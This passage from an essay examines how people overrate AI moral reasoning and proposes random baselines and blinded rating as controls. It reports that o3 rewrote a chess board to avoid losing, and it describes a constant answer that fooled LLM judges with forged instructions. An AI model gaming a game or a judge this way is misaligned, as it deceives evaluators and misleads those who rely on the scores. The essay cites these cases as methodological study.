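A member who tried such a prompt and got similar text might take it as confirmation. But many of these chatbots ran on the same model, and the prompts asked for the persona, so matching replies were not independent evidence. Outsiders who called the texts meaningless could not easily correct the interpretation, because members could say that outsiders had never had the experience.

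### The best of twenty transcripts

People rarely share a typical conversation with a chatbot. Suppose that a model's answers vary in how deep they seem, that the scores follow a bell curve, and that a user generates 20 answers at random and posts the best. The average score of the posted answer, in standard deviations above the model's mean, is

$$E[M_{20}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 20\,x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{19}\,dx \approx 1.87$$

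where $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of answers that score below $x$. If the model averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, the posted answer will average about 69. A second model that averages 60, with the same spread, would match that with only about one ordinary answer in five. Readers who compared the posted answer with a typical one from the second model would usually prefer the worse model.

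Rare events also become common when enough people look for them. If a model reverses itself in an uncannily apt way in 5% of conversations, someone who has 20 conversations has a 64% chance of seeing at least one such reversal:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

When a model has thousands of users, many will see a striking answer, and readers will pass on the most striking ones. The transcripts in circulation can all be genuine and still give a false idea of the model. A critic who posts the worst of 20 answers misleads readers just as much in the other direction.

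Selection can happen before anyone posts a transcript. The Sebeoks suspected that Koko's trainers had noticed one gesture out of many. Similarly, users who regenerate a dull answer until they get an interesting one may not remember how many they threw away. Readers need to know how many attempts a posted transcript came from to judge it. Publishing a full conversation, as the *Times* did, reduces selection within that conversation but doesn't show how many others were unremarkable.

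### Effort, prestige and agreement

In a 2010 essay, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber tried to explain why readers admire obscure intellectuals, which he called the *guru effect*. Normally, people who can't understand a text give up on it. But if they trust the writer, they assume that something important lies behind the difficulty and work to find it. Sperber wrote that readers too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp".

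Greengard said that in the second chess game, Kasparov might have tried for the draw against a human opponent in case there was a mistake, but against Deep Blue, "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". The more a model's mathematics or code impresses people, the more they may give its moral answers the benefit of the doubt, even if the skills have little to do with each other. Weintraub's whimsical program shows that prestige isn't always necessary, since the contest's judges had no reason to revere it.

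People can also be reluctant to give up an interpretation they have worked hard to reach. Eisenmann and colleagues suggested this about Garfinkel's students, who had to make sense of random advice. Patterson had spent six years with Koko by 1978 and called her a dear friend. Cause and effect are hard to separate in such cases, because people who believe there is something to find will also spend longer looking. Long acquaintance can also bring knowledge, and Patterson surely knew Koko's moods better than her critics did.

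Sperber argued that admiration for a text can escalate in a group because readers who can't judge it for themselves rely on the admiration of others, who may be relying on them. Suppose each reader of a difficult transcript has a 60% chance of correctly judging whether it is deep. If 11 readers judge independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If ten of them follow the first, all 11 will agree, but they will be right only 60% of the time. Their unanimous verdict would look more reliable than the independent readers' majority verdict, but it would be less reliable.

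Some people may also be more likely than others to see a mind in a chatbot. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, tested 13 traits in 23,400 conversations and measured how often users' messages treated the assistant as having a mind. Nine of the traits raised the share of such messages on average. Attachment anxiety, an insecure need for closeness, had the largest effect, at 13.4 percentage points. Effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict, added 7.6 points, in line with the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism.

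However, the users in this study were language models that the researchers had told to play people with particular traits. A model playing an anxious person relies on its training and may produce a stereotype. The choice of model also changed the results. Yan and colleagues counted questions such as "What do you think?" as treating the assistant as having a mind. When they excluded such questions, the effect of attachment anxiety fell by about half. They present the results as hypotheses to test on humans.

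### Reasons to see depth and reasons to deny it

A company can profit when its machine seems profound. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, IBM estimated that the 1996 match between Kasparov and Deep Blue had brought it more than $250 million of free favourable advertising. IBM's share price rose by over $4 after Deep Blue won the second game in 1997. This is not evidence that IBM encouraged anyone to misread the machine, and Deep Blue's own engineers later explained the bug.

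Companies can also encourage such readings without making any claim about their products. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) examines one way, marketing a chatbot as a companion. Another is training a model on users' approval, which may reward answers that flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, telling assistants to put the user's comfort first made them present themselves as having minds more often, but hardly changed how often the simulated users treated them as having minds.

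Other incentives favour dismissing signs of thought or feeling in a machine. A chatbot that seems to have feelings can embarrass its maker and raise questions about how to treat it, so Google and Microsoft had something to gain from a mundane explanation. Researchers who take a machine's apparent thoughts seriously risk looking naive. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* describes how twentieth-century scientists, who wanted to be rigorous and feared anthropomorphism, were too slow to recognise complex thinking in animals, which later research found in apes, crows and octopuses.

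Prejudice about the source can have the same effect. In the Loebner contest, three judges took Cynthia Clay, a human expert on Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human could know so much about him. *Mimicry Trap*, an essay in the philosophy of science, argues that people call a performance intelligent when it comes from a being they respect and imitation when it comes from one they distrust. This complaint is fair when the performances are equivalent, but the source can matter for good reasons. A model trained on human writing could produce "I have weighed both sides" without having done so, and an evaluator who knows this should want more evidence than the sentence.

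*Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) provides experimental evidence of such dismissal. Participants read remarks that did not literally fit their context and were attributed to either a person or an AI companion. They recognised irony in both, but were more likely to explain the AI's remarks as errors caused by misunderstanding the situation. Two electrical brain responses linked to working out what a speaker means were also weaker for the AI's remarks.

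These results count against the idea that people generally give an AI extra credit for being odd. Irony is a special case, though, because a listener has to decide that the speaker doesn't mean the words literally, whereas people can take the argument for an unexpected moral verdict at face value.

### Lessons from a chimp

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s with recent work on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers do not want. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, think both fields relied too much on anecdotes.

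The chimpanzee Washoe famously signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers took this as a new compound word, though she might have been naming the water and the bird separately. Researchers noted such feats without working out how often they would occur by chance. Research on sign language in apes collapsed after Terrace recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repetitive begging for an orange. Terrace had begun as an enthusiast who hoped Nim would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees.

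Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in AI research. One study reported that models hacked a chess program to avoid losing. They consider the claim justified for OpenAI's o3, because o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study's definition of a hack also covered moves that were merely unexpected, on the grounds that the model "may be trying to confuse the engine". A bad move would also fit that definition, like the Deep Blue move that Kasparov supposedly took for a lure.

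They also object to treating any departure from perfect behaviour as a sign of bad intent, because random variation alone will produce some departures. A model with contradictory instructions sounds sinister when it wavers between finishing its task and shutting down. They suggest testing whether it wavers the same way between recommending two desserts.

Summerfield and colleagues say they take the possibility of scheming seriously. They also warn of groupthink, since a small community with shared beliefs about AI wrote most of the papers. That is a reason to check the findings, but it doesn't make any of them false, and sceptics can be prone to groupthink too. Summerfield and colleagues' criticisms apply to studies published by mid-2025 and cannot settle what later models do.

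Defenders of the research can reply that some of it didn't need a control group. One clear violation is enough to show that a model doesn't always obey its rules, and one of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues criticise was presented as such an "existence proof". The comparison with apes is also imperfect because researchers can run the same prompt on a model a thousand times, whereas Terrace had only one chimpanzee, Nim, and could not rerun a conversation.

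Likewise, in moral reasoning, a single pair of transcripts is enough to prove that a model can reverse its verdict. But showing that the reversal was thoughtful, as with the claim about Washoe and the swan, requires knowing how often an equally impressive one would occur by chance.

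## Random baselines

A *random baseline* measures how often chance alone produces an impressive answer. Researchers can randomize the verdicts, the reasons or their order, keep everything else as close as possible to a model's real answers, and have people rate the randomized answers alongside the real ones. Only the difference between the two ratings is credited to the model, just as a drug is credited only with its effect beyond that of a placebo.

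### PARRY and its random twin

The best precedent comes from PARRY, a program that Kenneth Colby's group at Stanford built to imitate a paranoid patient. Colby and Hilf (1972) describe how it worked in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*. PARRY searched each message from an interviewer for word patterns that it classed as hostile, friendly or neutral. Insults raised its anger score, threats raised its fear score, and both raised its mistrust score. PARRY then picked a reply from lists of ready-made sentences, based on these scores and the topic. In one interview it produced a complaint about crooked gambling at a racetrack, followed by a worry that gangsters had too much power.

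Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype. Colby and Hilf mailed pairs of transcripts to other experts and asked which one came from the computer. Of the psychiatrists who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. Of the computer scientists, 32 were right and 35 were wrong. Guessing would have produced about the same results, so one might conclude that PARRY was an excellent imitation.

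In *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1973) then tested RANDOM-PARRY, which chose at random among PARRY's sentences, whatever the interviewer said. They sent its transcripts, each paired with a patient's, to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 correctly identified the machine and 35 did not, so RANDOM-PARRY had done as well as PARRY. In a later version of the paper, *Multidimensional Evaluation of a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1975) concluded that the test was "weak and nonchallenging".

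They had also asked psychiatrists to rate the replies on separate scales from 0 to 9, where a higher number means a more severe problem:

| Average rating | Patients | PARRY | RANDOM-PARRY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to understand language | 0.51 | 2.2 | 2.83 |
| Thought disorder | 2.99 | 3.78 | 5.94 |
| Bizarreness | 2.38 | 3.45 | 4.89 |
| Signs of brain disease | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.19 |

(PARRY's ratings come from a separate group of psychiatrists, who gave the patients broadly similar scores.) RANDOM-PARRY differed significantly from the patients on the first three scales. The psychiatrists noticed that its replies were odd, but this did not help them identify the machine, most likely because paranoid patients can also give bizarre replies.

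Someone judging a model's moral reasoning can be in the same position. She may notice that the model reversed its answer but not know whether the change came from thought or noise. If researchers ask her only how deep the model seems, she has to guess. They would learn more by asking whether the second answer addressed the reasons given in the first, or which facts of the case the verdict depended on.

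Specific ratings also showed where PARRY was weak. It covered about 73% of the distance from RANDOM-PARRY to the patients on thought disorder and about 57% on bizarreness, but only about a quarter on understanding language, where its lead over the random version was not statistically significant. Colby (1974), in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY*, reports that an improved version scored 5.48 for language comprehension, where higher is better, compared with 5.25 for its predecessor and 7.42 for patients. The improvement closed only about a tenth of the gap between PARRY and the patients.

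Colby also used the random version to answer a critic's objection that PARRY's sentences were so typically paranoid that they alone could explain its scores. Both versions used the same sentences, so PARRY's better scores must come from the way it chose among them. A language model's fluent moral vocabulary is in some ways like PARRY's stock of sentences, because it may impress readers by itself. A baseline therefore has to keep the same vocabulary to show what the reasoning adds.

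The PARRY study was small. Only about a third of the psychiatrists replied, 25 or 26 rated RANDOM-PARRY on each scale, and two psychiatrists had interviewed it. But the gaps on the specific scales were large, between 2.3 and 3 points out of 9.

### Four baselines for moral answers

Researchers can separately randomise the verdict in a moral answer, the reasons given for it, or the order of several answers. They can also hold the verdict steady to see what variation adds.

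| Baseline | How to make it | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip verdict | Toss a coin for each dilemma and have a model write the best case for the result | Whether raters can tell that the reasons did not produce the verdict |
| Swapped reasons | Give each dilemma the reasons that a model wrote for another one | Whether raters care how well the reasons fit the case |
| False development | Put answers from separate runs in random order and present them as one reasoner's successive thoughts | Whether raters see progress where there was none |
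| Steady match | Collect answers that agree on the verdict and match the varying ones in length and style | Whether variation earns credit by itself |

The coin-flip baseline works only for dilemmas in which both verdicts are defensible. Otherwise the coin flip will sometimes produce an indefensible verdict, and raters will reject the answer for that reason. The same model should write both sets of answers, one defending verdicts it chose and the other defending verdicts assigned by coin flip. If raters find the two sets equally deep, their ratings can't be used to tell how the model reached its verdict. The arguments could still be good, just as a barrister can argue well for an assigned client.

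*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a similar experiment on model judges that mark answers to questions about images. The researchers changed the explanations but not the answers, and found that plausible explanations could mislead the judges, though the size of the effect varied by judge and dataset. Those questions had correct answers, but a close moral case may have no agreed answer, which leaves a judge even more dependent on the explanation.

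Researchers could also include "placebic" explanations, which carry no information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes work by Langer and colleagues in which people noticed when an explanation was missing but could be satisfied by an empty one, especially when little was at stake. A moral equivalent would be "lying to him would be wrong because one ought not to do it". If raters scored this almost as highly as a real argument, they would be responding to little more than the word "because".

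It would be fairer to swap reasons between similar dilemmas and remove the names, leaving general remarks about honesty, dignity and trust that may suit many cases. If an answer about the dying father mentions a runaway trolley, every reader will see the mistake and easily prefer the real answer. When Kasat and colleagues had model judges assign answers to stages of moral reasoning, the average stage for six quite different dilemmas ranged only from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. A swapped answer would therefore sound about as advanced as the original, and raters could detect the swap only by checking the answer against the case.

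Swapping would also help with automatic marking. Even the small models that Zhu and Lazar tested captured more than 80% of the philosophers' points in the scoring guides. That would be impressive if the same answers captured only 30% of the points in a guide written for a different dilemma, but if they captured 70%, most of the score would come from points that suit almost any dilemma.

The same check could help explain what happened when Zhu and Lazar made the philosophers' narrower criteria more general. Every model's score rose, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, almost level with GPT-5.4's 89.9. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original wording had hidden the models' ability. But the broader criteria may just be easier to meet, even for a model that has missed the point. If answers to the wrong dilemma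 gained as much from the rewriting as answers to the right one, that would be strong evidence for this explanation. If they gained little, the new criteria would be fairer without being lax.

Two studies of training suggest that the effect of swapping may depend on how hard the problem is. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained models on reasoning steps unrelated to the problems they accompanied, and these models solved problems about as well as models trained on correct steps. But when *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tried swapped steps with grade-school maths, the models fell sharply behind those trained on correct steps as the problems required more operations. Both studies concern what models learn, not what readers notice, but readers may show the same pattern. General remarks about honesty could seem to fit a simple case about a lie but not one where six facts matter,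 so a good test would include both kinds of case.

The false-development baseline compares a conversation in which a model sees its earlier answers and reconsiders them with a shuffled set of answers from separate runs, which have no true order. Raters who see growth in the shuffled answers have supplied it themselves, as Garfinkel's students did with their random counsellor. The real answers will contain phrases such as "on reflection" that would identify them, so an editor should remove these phrases or add them to the shuffled answers.

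The steady match is easiest to make from a single model. Take the model that calls the daughter's lie permissible in 70% of runs. Researchers can make some pairs in which both answers say "permissible", some in which both say "wrong", and some with one of each. All the answers come from the same model, so they should be similar in style, and the researchers can select for length. The credit that raters give to the variation itself is

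$$\text{credit} = r_{PW} - \frac{r_{PP} + r_{WW}}{2}$$

where $r_{PW}$ is the average depth rating of the mixed pairs and $r_{PP}$ and $r_{WW}$ are those of the steady pairs. If the steady pairs average 4.8 and 5.0 and the mixed pairs 5.3, variation has earned 0.4 points. However, a mixed pair probably covers more considerations, with mercy in one answer and the father's right to the truth in the other. Some of the steady pairs should therefore discuss both considerations too, or raters may be rewarding breadth.

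### How much of a rating survives shuffling

Suppose raters score real sequences of answers at 5.1 for depth on a scale from 1 to 7, and shuffled sequences at 4.6. (These numbers are invented.) The lowest possible score is 1, so the share of the score above the minimum that survives shuffling is

$$\frac{4.6 - 1}{5.1 - 1} = \frac{3.6}{4.1} \approx 88\%$$

Only about 12% of the 5.1 comes from real development in the model's thinking, so an evaluator who took the score as a sign of that development would be relying mostly on something else. The other 88% is not necessarily a mistake, because the shuffled answers still contain whatever good points the model made in each run, and raters may rightly value those. The result is evidence only against the claim that the sequence shows a mind changing over time.

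The percentage also depends on the score used as the floor. Many raters never give a 1, even to meaningless answers. If they score those answers at 2.5, then 2.5 is a better floor than 1, and the surviving share falls to (4.6 − 2.5)/(5.1 − 2.5), or 81%. Studies should therefore include some meaningless answers to measure the floor.

Small samples make the surviving share very uncertain. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by 1.2 points and 50 people rate each kind of sequence, the difference of 0.5 could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 1, so the surviving share could be anywhere from 76% to 99%. With 200 people for each kind, the range narrows to 82–94%.

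### An experiment that could separate the views

These baselines show what raters respond to, but a direct test of the three views should also vary whether the verdicts change and whether the reasons are relevant. Researchers would prepare sets of four answers to the question about the dying father. In some sets all four answers would reach the same verdict, and in others they would split two and two. Some sets would give reasons that concern the case, such as how little time the father has left, and others would give equally fluent reasons taken from another dilemma. Each rater would see one of the four combinations and rate how deep the reasoning is.

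| Hypothesis | With relevant reasons | With irrelevant reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators mistake unpredictability for thought | The varying set seems deeper | The varying set seems deeper |
| Some inconsistency is good reasoning, and evaluators recognise it | The varying set seems deeper if its reasons explain the change | The varying set seems no deeper |
| The instability comes from the test | No particular difference | No particular difference |
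| Evaluators dismiss real reasoning as noise | The varying set seems shallower, even if its reasons explain the change | The varying set seems shallower |

The sets with irrelevant reasons matter most, because people who defend changes of verdict as good reasoning would not defend a change based on reasons from a different dilemma. If raters still find the varying set deeper than the steady one, they are giving credit for variation alone.

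Suppose evaluators rate relevant reasons 5.0 in the steady set and 5.4 in the varying set, and irrelevant reasons 3.1 and 3.5. Variation adds 0.4 points in both cases, as it would if evaluators were mistaking unpredictability for thought. If they instead rate the irrelevant reasons 3.1 and 2.9, variation raises ratings only when the reasons are relevant, and its effect differs by 0.6 points between the two kinds of reasons. With the same spread of ratings as before, researchers would need about 125 evaluators for each combination, or 500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They should also use several dilemmas, since a result from one could reflect something peculiar to it.

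To be fair to defenders of inconsistency, the comparison should include sets in which the facts change, because a model has little excuse for changing its verdict when the question stays the same. In half of the sets, the father could ask for the truth after the second answer. A model that then switches from "permissible" to "wrong" has responded to a relevant fact, and one that keeps saying "permissible" without comment has ignored it. Good judges of reasoning would prefer the varying set only when the facts change. Those who are merely impressed by variation would prefer it in both cases, and those who distrust any change would prefer the steady set in both.

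The view that the instability comes from the test concerns the source of reversals, so it leads to no firm prediction about these ratings. If it is right, varying sets should be hard to find among a model's real answers once researchers let the model answer freely and subtract its noise floor. If varying sets remain common, the test's format cannot be the whole explanation.

Raters should also answer specific questions, as the psychiatrists did for PARRY. For example, they could predict whether the model's verdict would change if the father had asked for the truth. Researchers can check this by running the model on the altered case, which would show whether a rater who sees depth can also predict what the model does. Such a question might distinguish reasoned answers from random ones even if the ratings of depth do not.

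### Constant answers and untrained networks

Other parts of AI research have recently adopted similar controls, and the results have been embarrassing for some popular measures. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question. On three well-known benchmarks that use a model judge, their best constant answer matched or beat the leading real models of the time:

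| Benchmark | Best constant answer | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (wins, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (wins) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The judge, a version of GPT-4 from 2023, was easy to hack but good at rejecting text that ignored the question. The winning answer copied the layout of the judge's instructions and inserted a forged question with two blank answers, which the judge then compared instead of the real ones. Constant answers that only praised themselves as accurate and well organised won less than 1% of the time when Zheng and colleagues submitted them.

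A constant moral answer would be harder to reject because it could be relevant to nearly every case. An example is "Honesty and compassion both matter here, and much depends on what the people affected would want." Anyone who builds a moral benchmark could submit this answer for every dilemma to see what score a model could get without reading the case.

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have met the same problem. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of "features", each active for particular kinds of text, such as dates or expressions of kindness. A language model then writes a description of each feature, and the feature scores well if the description predicts when it will be active. Researchers have often taken high scores as evidence that the tool has found concepts the network learned.

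In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the tool to networks with random internal weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, especially with larger models, the features scored about as well as those from trained networks. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a separate control, where the researchers scrambled a trained network's input so that a word no longer had a consistent representation. Much of what looked like learned structure may therefore have come from the text itself.

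As with PARRY, a more specific measure showed a difference that wasn't visible in the overall score. Heap and colleagues measured how much each feature depended on a single word. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random networks they still responded to only one or a few.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network trained but kept parts of the tool at or near random values. Their best version, whose features could move a limited distance from their random starting points, scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for a fully trained tool, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the network's factual answers. Versions with completely fixed parts did worse, scoring about 0.6 on the editing test. Saying that "random"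 features matched trained ones therefore exaggerates the result, because the features in the best version were only partly random.

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data in which they knew the true features. In the more realistic setting, three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers studying moral reasoning could create a similar known case by writing a simple program that decides cases by fixed rules, such as "a direct request for the truth outweighs comfort", and having a language model put its decisions into fluent prose. The stated reasons would then certainly determine the verdicts. If raters still scored these answers no higher than coin-flip answers, the ratings would be at fault, and a language model's failure to beat the coin flips would not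 show that it lacked depth.

### What a baseline leaves open

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "active" brain regions because it made so many comparisons that some looked significant by chance. The paper recommends testing claims about networks against several kinds of random alternative, since each tests something different. For instance, a network with entirely random weights shows what its architecture can do without learning, while a partly trained one shows what appears early in training.

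The paper also recommends using more than one random version. With $B$ of them, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. The same applies to shuffled moral answers. Five answers can appear in 120 different orders, and a few of those will look like progress by luck. A real sequence may beat a single shuffle only because that shuffle happened to be a poor one, but it would beat all 20 by chance less than 5% of the time.

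A weak baseline makes a model look better than it is. Almost any moral answer will beat random words or reasons that name the wrong people, so a researcher can get a good result from such a baseline without inventing any data. A baseline can also be too strong. If a coin flip picks the verdict and a leading model supplies the argument, the baseline contains plenty of real moral thought, and a model that only ties with it hasn't necessarily done badly. Researchers should report exactly what they left to chance, and ideally use baselines of several strengths.

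Even clearly beating a good baseline doesn't prove that a model's reasoning is deep. A model could beat swapped reasons by repeating details from the case. It could also give the same reasons as thoughtful people without those reasons influencing its verdict. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares the moral reasons that people and models give, treats similar reasons only as a description of what the models write, not as evidence of what caused their judgments.

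Even a simple program can beat a random baseline. PARRY worked by matching patterns of words and adjusting three numbers, but it was significantly less bizarre than a random version of itself, and its thinking seemed less disordered.

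## Blinded rating

In blinded rating, raters do not know where the material came from, which condition it belongs to or what the researchers expect to find. A random baseline is useful only if raters don't know which answers are random. Raters who know that a coin chose the verdict may find the argument for it hollow, however good it is, while those who know that a celebrated model wrote the argument may look harder for depth.

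### What to hide

| What raters should not know | What they might do if they knew | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The source (a person, a model, a coin flip) | Excuse or dismiss an argument because of who made it | Remove names and phrases such as "as an AI" |
| The model's reputation | Give a model that is good at mathematics the benefit of the doubt on ethics | Use code letters, and change them for each case |
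| The condition | Look for growth in answers marked "reconsidered" | Have someone outside the study assign random codes to the files |
| The order of the runs | Read a later answer as a correction of an earlier one | Shuffle the order for each rater |
| The hypothesis | Give the ratings they think the researchers want | Describe the task neutrally and explain its purpose afterwards |

A study of whether raters see a mind developing has to present the answers in some order, and the raters should not know whether it is the order in which the model gave them.

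Researchers can also reveal the conditions to raters, or mislead themselves. Someone who removes "on reflection" from transcripts may do it more carefully in the set she hopes will score well, so whoever edits the answers should not know which condition they came from either.

### Pictures that only the facilitator saw

The best-known case for hiding information from sincere, experienced people comes from facilitated communication, a method for people who cannot speak, many of them autistic. A facilitator supports the person's hand or arm while they type. Clients who had never shown that they could read seemed to type whole sentences this way, and their messages could affect where they lived and what medicines they took.

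Staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, took up facilitated communication in 1991 and set out to show that it worked. In *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication*, Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested the 12 most competent users in the centre's autism programme with nine facilitators. According to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a blog post by opponents of the method, the facilitators firmly believed in it, and with their help nine of the users regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations.

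The researchers asked each client to type the names of familiar objects shown in pictures. In some trials, only the client saw a picture, and the facilitator supported the typing as usual. In others, the client typed without support. In the rest, the client and the facilitator each saw a picture that the other could not see, and the two pictures were sometimes the same and sometimes different.

Across 180 trials, no client gave a clearly correct answer for a picture that the facilitator had not seen. When the client and facilitator saw different pictures, the only correct labels were for the facilitator's picture.

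The trials with different pictures were the most revealing. A client who failed when the facilitator saw nothing might have been nervous or tired. But nerves would not explain why a client who saw a key typed "cup" when the facilitator saw a cup. Wheeler and colleagues concluded that the facilitators were determining the messages without knowing it.

In a separate study, Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 autistic people before and after 20 hours of training in the method. Some facilitators reported new abilities in their clients during the training, but no client showed unexpected literacy when the facilitator could not see or hear the questions.

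The blog post describes the facilitators at the centre as devastated by their results, but other believers did not give up. Some argued that autistic people have trouble finding words, especially under pressure. That could explain silence or a wrong word, but the clients typed plenty of answers, and some of these named the facilitator's picture. Two proponents, Broderick and Kasa-Hendrickson, later cited the study as evidence that critics assume disabled people are incompetent. (The blog's writer opposes the method and may not have put the proponents' case at its strongest.)

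Believers also relied on evidence that could never count against the method. Before the test, the facilitators asked the clients through facilitated communication whether they wanted to help prove that the method was real, and all of them agreed. When anyone asks a client whether the messages are his own, the reply comes through the same facilitator. Facilitators could not feel themselves steering the messages, so their experience gave them no reason to doubt the method.

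Researchers can run a version of the different-picture trial with moral answers by telling raters something false about what they are reading. Half the raters would see a real conversation in which a model reconsiders the dying father's case, and half would see shuffled answers from separate runs. Within each half, the researchers would describe the material to some raters as one conversation and to others as separate runs. Suppose these are the average ratings for depth, on a scale from 1 to 7:

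| What raters read | Described as one conversation | Described as separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversation | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Shuffled answers | 5.1 | 4.3 |

In this invented example, the description adds 0.8 points and the text adds only 0.2. The raters would mostly be reporting what the researchers had told them, though they might believe they had found it in the transcript.

### Moral Turing tests

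In a *moral Turing test*, people try to tell a machine's moral answers from a person's. In a variant, they judge which answers are better without being told that a machine wrote any. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran both versions with 286 Americans for *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. Participants compared ten pairs of short passages, one by a university student and one by GPT-4, on whether acts such as armed robbery or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant were wrong.

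Participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on seven of ten qualities, including trustworthiness, virtue and fairness. The lead was largest for intelligence, where a typical participant preferred GPT-4's passage in three more pairs than the student's. For virtue the lead was only one pair, and ratings of compassion did not differ significantly.

The blinding worked until the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair. Before that, only seven participants had guessed unprompted that a machine wrote some of the passages. Once told, 80% of participants picked the right passage more than half the time. About 70% said afterwards that word choice had differed, and the same share mentioned length. Readers in 2026 see far more text from chatbots and may recognize it without being told.

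The researchers picked the best student passages from a pool of 68 writers and used GPT-4's first attempt at each question, so selection did not cause GPT-4's lead, but style may have. GPT-4's passages were longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to stylistic language.

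Matching a professional's advice is harder than matching a student's. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and saw no significant difference in nuance. A single rating for "quality" would have hidden that GPT-4o scored higher on thoughtfulness but not significantly higher on nuance.

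### What a label does to a rating

These comparisons show how people rate a machine's moral advice when they don't know its source. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) measured what happens when people do know. They took 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist" and gave GPT-4 one sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that style would matter less. They then randomly assigned 642 people to three groups.

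One group saw only the dilemmas and chose AI advice over a human expert's 27.4% of the time. A second group read both pieces of advice with correct labels and preferred the AI's 46.8% of the time. A third group read the same advice without labels and preferred the AI's 53.7% of the time.

The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret, because the first group said whom they would like to ask and the second which advice was more useful. The last two groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the labels probably caused the difference of about seven points between them. From the researchers' statistical model, one can also work out whether the labels hurt the AI or helped the expert:

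| Average usefulness (1–7) | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's advice | 4.90 | 5.05 |
| Appiah's advice | 5.18 | 4.94 |

The labels lowered GPT-4's rating by about 0.15 points, which is not significant on its own, and raised the human expert's by about 0.24. Some of the apparent prejudice against machines may therefore be respect for experts. In a study comparing two models, a famous name might raise one model's ratings in the same way.

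In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) had 230 participants read unlabelled justifications written by people or by models from the GPT-3.5 family. Participants said whether they agreed with each justification and guessed its source, receiving a small payment for each correct guess. For dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five others, they agreed more with the models' justifications. Yet they agreed less with justifications they believed came from a machine, whoever had written them.

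Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI, but people may instead attribute an answer to a machine because they dislike it. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the labels themselves. The payment may also have led participants to search for clues to the source instead of thinking about the argument.

Labels can also help a machine, as ChatGPT's name did among people who followed the advice in Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's experiment. Since a label can push ratings in either direction, researchers can't remove its effect with a fixed correction. In a study with labels, distrust of machines could cancel out a tendency to see depth in unstable answers, so raters would appear to make neither mistake.

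### Meaningless items that sound lofty

Grand language may still mislead blinded raters. Psychologists who study moral judgment have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. The Defining Issues Test, which James Rest's group first published in 1974, is based on Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. People read a dilemma and twelve considerations that might bear on it, rate the importance of each, and rank the top four.

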